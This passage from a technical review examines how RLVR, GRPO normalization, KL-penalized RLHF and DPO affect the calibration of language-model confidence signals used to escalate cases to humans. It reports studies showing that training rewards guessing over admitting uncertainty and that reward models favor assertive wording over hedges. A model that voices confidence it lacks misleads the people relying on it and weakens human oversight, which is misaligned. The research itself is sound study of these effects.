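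When there are many options, an action's probability can be far below its chance of success, even without an entropy bonus. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, trained a controller to pick one of 729 configurations for a language model, which varied in settings such as the prompt style, the amount of retrieved material and the number of verification passes. Paul tested two learning methods over 240 episodes and recorded the softmax score of each chosen configuration as a possible signal for escalating to a human. The average score was 0.0014 with both methods, but the system succeeded in 64% of episodes with one and 58% with the other. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.607.

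The controller had barely learned to distinguish the configurations, so each had a probability close to 1/729 (about 0.0014). A very strong entropy bonus would produce the same pattern. Under any ordinary threshold, the system would escalate every episode, including the majority that succeed. Paul suggests fitting a temperature on held-out episodes, or using the best configuration's lead over the runner-up as the confidence signal, but has not tested either. Both would use the same nearly equal scores. A temperature could raise the average score to about 60%, but if the small differences between scores are mostly noise, enlarging them would not show which episodes are likely to fail.

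## Rewards that count only right answers

Entropy bonuses and clipping limits affect how quickly a policy concentrates its probability, but the pressure to concentrate comes from the reward. In RLVR the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it does not depend on the model's confidence.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, compares several answers to the same question by turning the reward r_i of each answer i into an advantage:

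A_i = (r_i − m) / σ

Here m is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If six of eight answers are right, m is 0.75 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

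Dividing by σ makes training less noisy by keeping the updates at a similar size whatever the scale of the rewards.

A reward for correctness alone gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. If the model has a 5% chance of getting a hard question right, a guess earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this incentive to guess a key limitation of RLVR. If one of eight responses is a lucky guess, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, whether they are confident errors or admissions of ignorance. If an error is ten times as bad for an operator as a question to a human, the operator wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above 90%, but this reward favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

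The reward does not train the model to state its confidence accurately either. A right answer gets the same reward whether the model says it is "55% sure" or "99% sure". Stated confidence can still drift, because training reinforces every token of a successful response, including any statement of confidence.

### A reward for honest forecasts, undone by normalization

Rewarding accurate probabilities does not necessarily prevent overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probability earns the highest expected reward, yet GRPO still produced extreme overconfidence.

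The first experiment used 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories. In each category, the answer was "yes" at a hidden rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model was as simple as possible and chose one of 99 tokens, standing for 1% to 99%. In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real experiments with CRISPR, a tool for altering the activity of genes. It estimated the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a certain trait of a cell. The test used genes that were not in the training data.

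Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with a version that skips the division by σ, and with two other algorithms, RLOO and PPO, that subtract an expected reward but also do not divide by σ.

| Training | Synthetic: ECE | Synthetic: AUROC | Synthetic: accuracy | CRISPR: ECE | CRISPR: AUROC | CRISPR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
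| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here measures only whether the forecast falls on the correct side of 50%. It barely differs between the methods, so a team that measured only accuracy would miss the fault.

On the synthetic questions, the model trained with GRPO forecast 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. It was right 75% of the time at 99% confidence, which accounts for its entire ECE of 0.24. Its AUROC of 0.75 overstates how useful its confidence is for escalation, because AUROC in this experiment measures how well the forecasts rank "yes" outcomes above "no" outcomes. The model's confidence in its own answer is 99% on every question, so it can't help decide which answers to escalate.

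If sending a question to a human costs $1, an error costs $10, and rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a system with calibrated forecasts would act on the fifth of the questions where it is at least 90% sure. It would send the rest to a human, for a total cost of about $900 per thousand questions. The GRPO model would act on every question, which would cost about $2,500. Changing its threshold could lower that to $1,000 at best, by sending every question to a human.

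The CRISPR result probably overstates what a careful team would see. The GRPO run's reward on validation data began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept a late version of the model because they wanted to know where training would lead. A team watching that reward would have stopped sooner. A right-or-wrong reward would provide no such warning, since it measures only accuracy.

The division causes the bias because all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 70%, and half the group forecasts 70% while the other half forecasts 90%. If the outcome is "yes", the bolder forecast earns 0.25 more. If it is "no", it earns 1.10 less. On average that is

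0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 = −0.15

so the honest forecast wins. But with only two reward values in equal numbers, subtracting the mean and dividing by σ turns them into +1 and −1 whichever outcome occurs. The small gain and the large loss now count the same. The bolder forecast averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training reinforces it.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with groups of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A more confident "yes" forecast is then favored whenever "yes" is even slightly more likely than not.

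For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate expected advantage for a forecast f when the true chance is p:

p·(r(f, yes) − μ_yes)/σ_yes + (1 − p)·(r(f, no) − μ_no)/σ_no

The μ and σ terms are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards under each outcome. Once the forecasts lean toward "yes", rewards vary more when the outcome is "no", because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. Dividing by the larger σ_no shrinks the penalty for overconfident misses. If the forecasts cluster tightly around the true probability of 70%, the formula pulls them toward 84%. Once they reach 84%, it pulls them toward 93%, and so on up to the top of the scale.

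The same fault appears in much larger models. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters to search the news and forecast events, some with more than two possible outcomes. Normalization made the probabilities worse but left the accuracy of the top choice largely unchanged. They add that with many outcomes, the distortion can make the forecast overconfident, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on how much the rewards vary under each outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) also tests GRPO without the division, on the grounds that a forecaster needs the signal from rare, heavily penalized misses to learn calibration.

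This explanation does not apply to ordinary RLVR, where the only rewards are 1 and 0, so there is no large penalty to shrink. On a question with a fixed answer, the division multiplies every advantage in the group by the same number. This changes how much the question counts in training, but not which responses are reinforced. Dropping the division should therefore fix a forecaster, but it should not remove the overconfidence that comes from rewarding correctness alone.

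### Token probabilities under a right-or-wrong reward

Some direct evidence supports this. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two math models with a version of GRPO without the division or a KL penalty. As accuracy rose, the average token probability became steadily worse at ranking right responses above wrong ones.

Wang, Lou and colleagues show that GRPO's update amounts to increasing a sum of gaps, one for each pair of right and wrong responses to the same question. Each gap is the right response's average log probability minus the wrong one's. Because the gaps are simply added, a pair that is already in the correct order can keep raising the total while another pair gets worse. If one gap grows from 0.5 to 1.5 and another falls from 0.1 to −0.2, the total rises from 0.6 to 1.3 even though the second pair is now in the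 wrong order. They propose an objective that concentrates on the badly ordered pairs instead.

The proof shows only that better ranking isn't guaranteed, not that ranking must get worse. The paper attributes the decline itself to overfitting to easy examples, which raises the probability of right and wrong responses together. Its measure compares responses to the same question, while an escalation gate has to compare different questions. A signal could therefore get worse at picking the best of several answers and still show which questions are hard.

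In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO. Over time, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a drop in standard deviation from about 0.08 to 0.03).

The figure doesn't label the signal these numbers describe. The overconfidence scores plotted beside them, 0.312 before training and 0.362 after, match the paper's results for token probabilities averaged over five benchmarks. But the 0.88 can't come from those results. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so with an accuracy of 49.0% and an ECE of 0.311, it can be no higher than 0.80. The curve may show a different average of token probabilities, or different questions, so its upward trend is easier to trust than its exact values.

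The benchmark results separate the two signals clearly.

| Qwen3-8B, average of five math benchmarks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE improved for both signals because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already too high. AUROC fell for both, and stated confidence ended up little better than chance. A new threshold on the token probabilities could still usefully separate right answers from wrong ones, but a threshold on stated confidence hardly could. However, on each of three code-writing benchmarks in the same paper, GRPO raised AUROC, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

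Ma and colleagues explain why putting all the probability on one answer hurts on new questions. A model's probabilities change smoothly between similar inputs, but the right answer can change abruptly. So a model that puts all its probability on one answer to each training question will tend to do the same on similar questions that it gets wrong.

They also prove that the update that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. The proof assumes the model is overconfident overall but more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Shifting probability toward right responses then raises average confidence, while calibration requires it to fall. They therefore train the answer and the stated confidence separately.

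The conflict is real but narrower than it sounds, because the proof holds fixed the accuracy that confidence is supposed to match. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 on right responses and 0.90 on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.92, a gap of 52 points. If training makes it right 50% of the time and changes nothing else, average confidence rises only to 0.925 and the gap shrinks to 42.5 points. That is how ECE can fall during training that never rewards calibration. (The proof also leaves out that training raises the token probabilities of individual responses, which works in the other direction.)

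### Why the final answer token shows so little doubt

Many gates use a narrower signal, the probability of the one token that states the decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured this probability in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), using a content moderation task and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples per task, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels. The table gives accuracy, then ECE in percentage points.

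| Task and model | Before training | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | 67.5%, 29.9 | 73.7%, 24.4 | 68.6%, 7.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, 8B | 80.5%, 16.8 | 83.8%, 14.8 | 81.3%, 6.0 |
| Moderation, 1.7B | 82.2%, 16.2 | 87.8%, 12.2 | 83.7%, 3.5 |
| Moderation, 8B | 81.8%, 17.3 | 88.8%, 10.7 | 88.1%, 3.9 |

GRPO lowered ECE in every row, but only because the models got more answers right. If the model in the first row was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was roughly the sum of its accuracy and ECE, which was 97.4% before training and 98.1% after. Yaldiz and colleagues' plots also show most scores near 1 before and after GRPO.

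The comparison doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration better than reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned models answered immediately, while the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. Cross-entropy on the labels is a proper scoring rule, so it probably helped keep the fine-tuned models calibrated. But the lack of written reasoning could also explain their calibration, because any uncertainty then has to appear in the probabilities for the answer token. Fine-tuning a model that reasons, or applying GRPO to one that doesn't, would separate the two explanations.

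Other experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that the reasoning matters a lot. The researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the models before any training. The answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of responses, depending on the model and task, whether or not the answer was right, so GRPO did not create this overconfidence.

They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and its answer token again had a probability close to 1. They conclude that the token merely extracts a decision already made in the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the text points to "B", not how likely "B" is to be right.

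The model's overall probability for an answer averages over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model attempts a question ten times, and its reasoning leads to B in seven attempts and D in three. In each attempt, it assigns its final answer token a probability above 99%. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model happens to write, so a gate that reads only one answer token's probability misses it. Agreement across the samples would be 0.7, which reflects this uncertainty. Agreement is therefore the better signal for a reasoning model, at least until training has concentrated the reasoning so much that the samples agree too.

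Yaldiz and colleagues argue that GRPO can't correct the answer token's calibration because almost no responses have moderate confidence for it to reinforce. That is true, but a right-or-wrong reward would not favor such responses even if they were common. As they also note, a well-calibrated token with a probability of 0.70 would become more probable whenever it earned a reward.

Recalibration after training helps correct the average confidence level. On the moderation task, fitting an increasing curve that maps scores to accuracy cut the ECE of the smallest GRPO model from 12.2 to 4.8 points, but on a different set of moderation prompts, the same curve left it at 12.8. ECE doesn't measure whether the scores separate good decisions from bad ones. Nearly every score was above 0.99, so rounding could erase any differences between them.

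### Stated confidence in models that reason

Several studies of stated confidence seem to contradict this. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. Each model placed its confidence in one of ten ranges. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, even on factual questions where they were no more accurate. On a trivia test, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose one of the top two ranges more than 80% of the time, while a reasoning model built on the same base used more of the ranges.

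The improvement seems to come from the doubts a model writes down as it works. Yoon and colleagues removed the rejected alternatives and second thoughts from one model's reasoning, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. On the trivia questions, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. They also gave ordinary models three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to imitate, without any training, and calibration improved in all three models they tried.

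These results are mainly about reasoning before answering and provide little evidence about the effect of the reward. Some of the reasoning models learned by imitating another model's outputs and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. It compares two reasoning models trained by imitation with versions of the same models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. On four math, science and logic tests, the added training lowered the ECE of stated confidence in all eight comparisons and raised AUROC in six. Higher accuracy can't explain all of these improvements, because on competition math the larger model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 51.3% while its ECE improved from 0.240 to 0.183 and its AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.928.

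The type of signal explains much of the apparent conflict, as the table shows. The arrows run from before the change listed in the third column to after it.

| Study | Signal | What changed | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz and colleagues, CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | Final answer token | GRPO | 0.299 → 0.244 | – |
| Ma and colleagues, five math tests | Token probabilities | GRPO | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
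| Ma and colleagues, five math tests | Stated confidence | GRPO | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Zeng and colleagues, competition math, 14B | Stated confidence | Reinforcement learning after imitation | 0.342 → 0.222 | 0.847 → 0.873 |
| Yoon and colleagues, trivia, GLM-4-32B | Stated confidence | Examples of slow reasoning, no training | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 |

The model generates its final answer token after the reasoning has settled on one answer, so the token's probability is nearly always close to 1. A confidence stated after the same reasoning can reflect how many alternatives the reasoning covered and how firmly it ruled them out. Longer, more exploratory reasoning can therefore improve the stated confidence while the token's probability stays near 1.

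This doesn't explain why Ma and colleagues found that GRPO made stated confidence worse at ranking answers, while Zeng and colleagues mostly found the opposite. One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-8B in its "non-thinking" mode, which skips long exploratory reasoning, so its output may have contained fewer expressions of doubt to base its confidence on. The two studies also used different training data and prompts.

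A model can be better calibrated than before and still be badly overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, so with an escalation threshold of 0.80, many of those answers would never reach a human. The overconfidence got worse when the models reasoned for longer. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that forcing a model to continue its reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration.

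Zeng and colleagues also found that reasoning models declined to answer far less often on two factual tests. An ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined 2,492 times, the reasoning model trained by imitation 76 times, and the version with added reinforcement learning 63 times. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same counts as evidence of an "RLVR tax", in which training turns abstentions into confident answers. But nearly all of the drop came with the imitation stage, so the reward for correctness did not directly cause most of it in this model. Such a reward may have contributed indirectly, because the model imitated responses from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been through reinforcement learning.

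## Preference training: the KL penalty and reward models that favor confident wording

Most answers from a language model can't be checked automatically the way a math answer can. Preference training relies on human judgments, so its reward is less directly tied to correctness than the reward in RLVR. Its main regularizer, the KL penalty, is unusual because it tends to protect the confidence signal. A pretrained model is often well calibrated, and the penalty discourages training from moving it far from where it started.

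### How the penalty and the reward set the odds

Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which response people prefer. They then train a reward model, which gives each response a score r, by minimizing

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This loss gives a lead in reward a definite meaning. If 73% of raters prefer one response to another, the loss is lowest when that response's reward is higher by 1, because σ(1) = 0.73.

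In RLHF, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model π to maximize

Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

over the possible responses y. The reference model π_ref is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. As with the entropy bonus, substituting this into the objective leaves β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π equals π*. The difference is that each answer now starts from the probability it already had.

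When there are only two possible answers, a and b, Z cancels as well:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r_a − r_b)/β

At its optimum, training with a KL penalty adds an answer's reward lead, divided by the penalty coefficient β, to the answer's log-odds. Suppose the reference model gives answer a a probability of 0.60 (odds of 1.5 to 1), and a's reward is higher by 1, which corresponds to 73% of raters preferring it. At β = 0.5 the odds grow by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, and the probability rises to 0.92. At β = 0.1 they grow by a factor of about 22,000 and the probability rises to 0.99997, so the model is nearly certain of an answer that 73% of raters prefer. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF with a KL penalty causes such a "preference collapse" even when the reward model is perfect. Actual training usually stops short of the optimum,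 and values of β, like entropy coefficients, are hard to compare between systems.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Solving the best-policy formula for the reward gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. DPO puts this reward into the preference loss above, replacing π* with the model being trained. The term β·log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but in practice, if each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's reward lead grows, so it sets no limit on that lead. Smoothed preference labels set only a loose limit. A target of 0.95 allows a reward lead of 2.94, which at β = 0.1 is a shift of 29 in the log-odds.

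The effect on an escalation gate depends on how the reward lead varies between cases. In the 1,000-case example, suppose each case has two possible answers and the reward for the model's answer is always 1 higher than for the other. At β = 0.5, the three groups' scores rise from 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 to 0.993, 0.967 and 0.88. With the old threshold, the system acts on 900 cases and the cost rises from 700 to 1,000, but a new threshold of 0.985 brings it back to 700. At β = 0.1, all three scores are above 0.9999 and first differ in the fifth decimal place.

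A reward lead unrelated to correctness does more damage. Raters might prefer a reassuring answer most strongly when the facts are unclear. If the lead is 2 on the coin-toss cases and zero on the rest, confidence on the coin-toss cases rises to 0.98 at β = 0.5, above the 95% group. With the threshold at 0.90, the system acts on both of those groups and asks about the 80% group, for a total cost of 1,100. Asking about every case would cost 1,000, which is the lowest cost any threshold on this score can achieve.

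The shift can also improve the signal if the reward tracks correctness and β matches the strength of the evidence, because adding log-odds is the correct way to combine independent evidence. If a reward lead of 1 multiplied the odds that an answer is right by 2.7, β = 1 would be the correct setting, and β = 0.1 would count the same evidence ten times.

### Token probabilities

The best-known measurements are on models that are several generations old. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D against how often that option was right, on part of the MMLU exam. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training clearly worsened its calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that the probabilities of a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless also looked very miscalibrated. Using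 a temperature of 2.5 for every test largely fixed the problem.

It is a little surprising that a single temperature was enough, because temperature scaling divides the log-odds, while preference training adds to them. The two cancel only if the reward lead was proportional to the log-odds the model already had. For example, a temperature of 2.5 undoes training that moved 0.60 to 0.73 and 0.90 to 0.996 but left 0.50 alone. If training had instead added 2 to the log-odds of every case, the same temperature would bring cases that started at 0.50 down from 0.88 only to 0.69, and cases that started at 0.95 would end up at 0.88. The result suggests that this reward mostly amplified the model's existing confidence, which is the easiest kind of distortion to correct. More intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix, according to the paper.

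In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), fitting a temperature on labeled cases reduced one post-trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.8% to 4.1%. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues argue that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. They trained a small add-on to predict a temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks.

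Scores at the top of the scale are harder to repair. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Any threshold on GPT-4o Mini's raw score must treat all of those questions the same way, so an operator cannot set one that lets the system handle only its safest 30% of cases. Recalibration still brought the average ECE below 5% on most benchmarks, and rejecting questions with a calibrated confidence below, for example, 90% kept the error rate on the rest to roughly 10%.

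None of this shows that preference training is the cause, because comparing a pretrained model with a finished one treats all of post-training as a single step. Supervised instruction tuning can also make a model overconfident, as Huang and colleagues found. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated the stages in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tuned LLaMA-7B on synthetic instructions, then applied PPO with a reward model trained on responses that GPT-4 had ranked. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU. Instruction tuning made ECE worse, and longer tuning made it worse still. Three rounds of RLHF after instruction tuning added no significant miscalibration.

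That is a counterexample, though it comes from a mild form of RLHF. To save computation, Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. Their instruction-tuning experiments show that this technique limits damage to calibration, so it may have worked here like an extra KL penalty. The instruction-tuned model had also lost some of its calibration before RLHF. The safest conclusion is probably that RLHF can leave token probabilities about as well calibrated as they were before, but that developers of stronger systems shouldn't assume it did.

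Most of these studies report only ECE. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) also reports the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. RLHF generally worsened both measures for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This is some evidence that RLHF worsens the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the level of confidence, at least when training goes far enough.

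### Agreement among sampled answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured sampling agreement with 50 samples per question. It covered over 650 evaluations on trivia and math questions, with models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. By this measure, base models, which have only been through pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly every test where they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

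Nobody explicitly trains a base model to give its top answer as often as that answer is correct, but the pretraining loss may explain why it does. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% of the time on some set of questions, but that answer is correct on only 60% of them. Making every phrasing of that answer slightly less likely would lower the cross-entropy loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its loss. It is still a conjecture that pretraining finds these adjustments if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

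The adjustments in the proof multiply a response's probability by an exponential factor and rescale, and the KL-regularized optimum does the same with exp(r/β) as the factor. Pretraining has therefore already made the useful adjustments that depend only on the model's own confidence. A reward that favors the most likely answer just for being the most likely makes a calibrated model overconfident. Only a reward with new information about which answers are right can avoid this.

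Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated, while the version with DPO on top was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that DPO causes the miscalibration, whereas the LLaMA experiment implicated supervised fine-tuning. The results may differ because the two experiments used different confidence signals and different data. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule only for the data a model is trained on, so several passes over a narrow set of synthetic instructions can still worsen the model's calibration on exam questions.

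Step-by-step reasoning makes calibration harder because the model can't predict its answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned through math problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but only a modest share of the samples gave it. A gate based on agreement among samples would send many of those correct answers to a human. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on competition problems, so a threshold chosen on one set would fail on the other.

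More seriously, preference training could remove the variation among answers that agreement is meant to measure. Liu sampled ten answers to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers from Qwen3-14B fell into a single group. For each training stage, the next table gives the share of the first 200 questions where all ten answers formed one group, and the average number of groups per question.

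| Model line | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0%, 9.3 groups | – | 28.5%, 3.6 groups |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr (DPO) | 0.0%, 9.3 groups | 1.5%, 8.6 groups | 4.0%, 8.0 groups |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Tulu-3 (DPO and RLVR) | 0.0%, 9.5 groups | 0.0%, 9.0 groups | 0.5%, 9.3 groups |

After fine-tuning, Qwen's answers became much less varied, while Tulu-3's became slightly more varied. Zephyr and Tulu-3 were both trained with DPO at β = 0.1, so the penalty's strength doesn't explain the difference between them. Liu suggests the preference data and the added RLVR stage as likely reasons. Qwen's developers have not published a version with only supervised fine-tuning, so no one can say how much of the loss of variety in Qwen came from preference training.

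The size of the effect also depends heavily on how one decides that two answers match.

| How answers are grouped | Questions | Share with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of letter pairs | All 790 | 40% |
| Similarity of text embeddings | All 790 | 79% |
| Overlap of letter pairs | First 200 | 28.5% |
| Mutual entailment, three models | First 200 | 6% to 9% |

The share also depends on answer length. On 50 of the questions, it fell from 32% when answers were limited to 40 tokens to 8% when the limit was 200. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, and when answers are compared by overlap of letter pairs, different wording is counted as a different answer. Base models ramble more, so some of the variety in their column is probably due to wording too.

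On the questions where every sample matched, agreement has an AUROC of 0.500 and token entropy has 0.603. Agreement can only get 0.500 there because every question in that subset has the same agreement score. Agreement could still be useful to a gate if unanimous answers are right more often than divided ones, so the results for all 790 questions are better evidence. On those, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.548 with letter-pair grouping and 0.542 with embeddings, compared with 0.599 for the token entropy of a single answer. A third sampling method, which compares one answer with five others, reached 0.588, and its difference from token entropy could easily be due to chance. All of these are weak signals on a test designed to draw out confident mistakes.

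Liu explains the pattern as a decoupling, in which preference training removes variety between answers but leaves uncertainty about individual tokens largely intact. The stage-by-stage numbers don't support this very well. The finished Mistral model kept 66% of its base model's token entropy but 87% of its semantic entropy. Qwen may behave differently, but it wasn't compared in this way.

Liu advises distrusting sampling if, on more than 5% of questions, all the sampled answers fall into a single group. But the choice of grouping method can by itself move a model across that threshold, and a model that can reliably answer a question should give the same answer every time. An operator with labeled cases would learn more by checking how often the unanimous answers are right. Unanimity is a good reason to act if they are right 99% of the time, but if the figure is 70%, drawing more samples won't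 help identify the wrong ones.

### Confidence that the model states

A model's statement of confidence is part of its response, so the reward model scores it too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how an OpenAssistant reward model scored plain answers, answers with an assertive phrase and answers with a hedge. It also measured how often people relied on each type.

| Wording | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
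|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Assertive | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

The reward model penalized hedging more than it rewarded assertiveness, since plain answers scored far above assertive ones. But people relied on plain answers almost as much as on assertive ones, so training away the hedges is enough to make readers overconfident. Plain wording scored 5.9 higher than hedged wording. With a KL penalty weight of β = 1, a model that originally hedged half its answers would, at the optimum, hedge about one in 360. Even at the highest sampling temperature, the models still tended to choose assertive phrases over hedges.

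Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how numerical confidence scores affect reward models. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response is known to be better, and appended a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two responses were identical apart from the score, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence one a higher reward, even when the response was bad and high confidence was unreasonable. When the researchers gave the better response low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than before.

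The test is somewhat artificial because, as Leng and colleagues point out, preference data rarely contains confidence scores. The reward models therefore had little basis for scoring a line such as "Confidence: 2" and may have treated it as a low rating of the response. The bias still matters when responses must include confidence scores during training, because the reward model then grades those scores even if it hasn't learned to do so.

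They proposed two fixes. PPO-M trains the reward model a little further on the four combinations of good or bad response and high or low confidence, with the loss

−log σ(r_good,high − r_good,low) − log σ(r_bad,low − r_bad,high)

so that high confidence earns more on good responses and less on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, computes the reward r̂ of what remains, and then adjusts it:

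r = r̂ + 2·(r̂ − average)·(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the average is a running average of recent rewards. If the average is 2, a response with an original reward of 3 gets an adjusted reward of 3.8 when its stated confidence is 0.9 and 2.4 when it is 0.2. A response with an original reward of 1 gets 0.2 when its stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.6 when it is 0.2.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. For the model in the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, but training used the ordinary reward model.

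| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SciQ: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 87.3% | 0.093 | 0.607 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 91.1% | 0.068 | 0.651 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 90.4% | 0.096 | 0.505 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89.8% | 0.027 | 0.612 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 90.6% | 0.032 | 0.589 |

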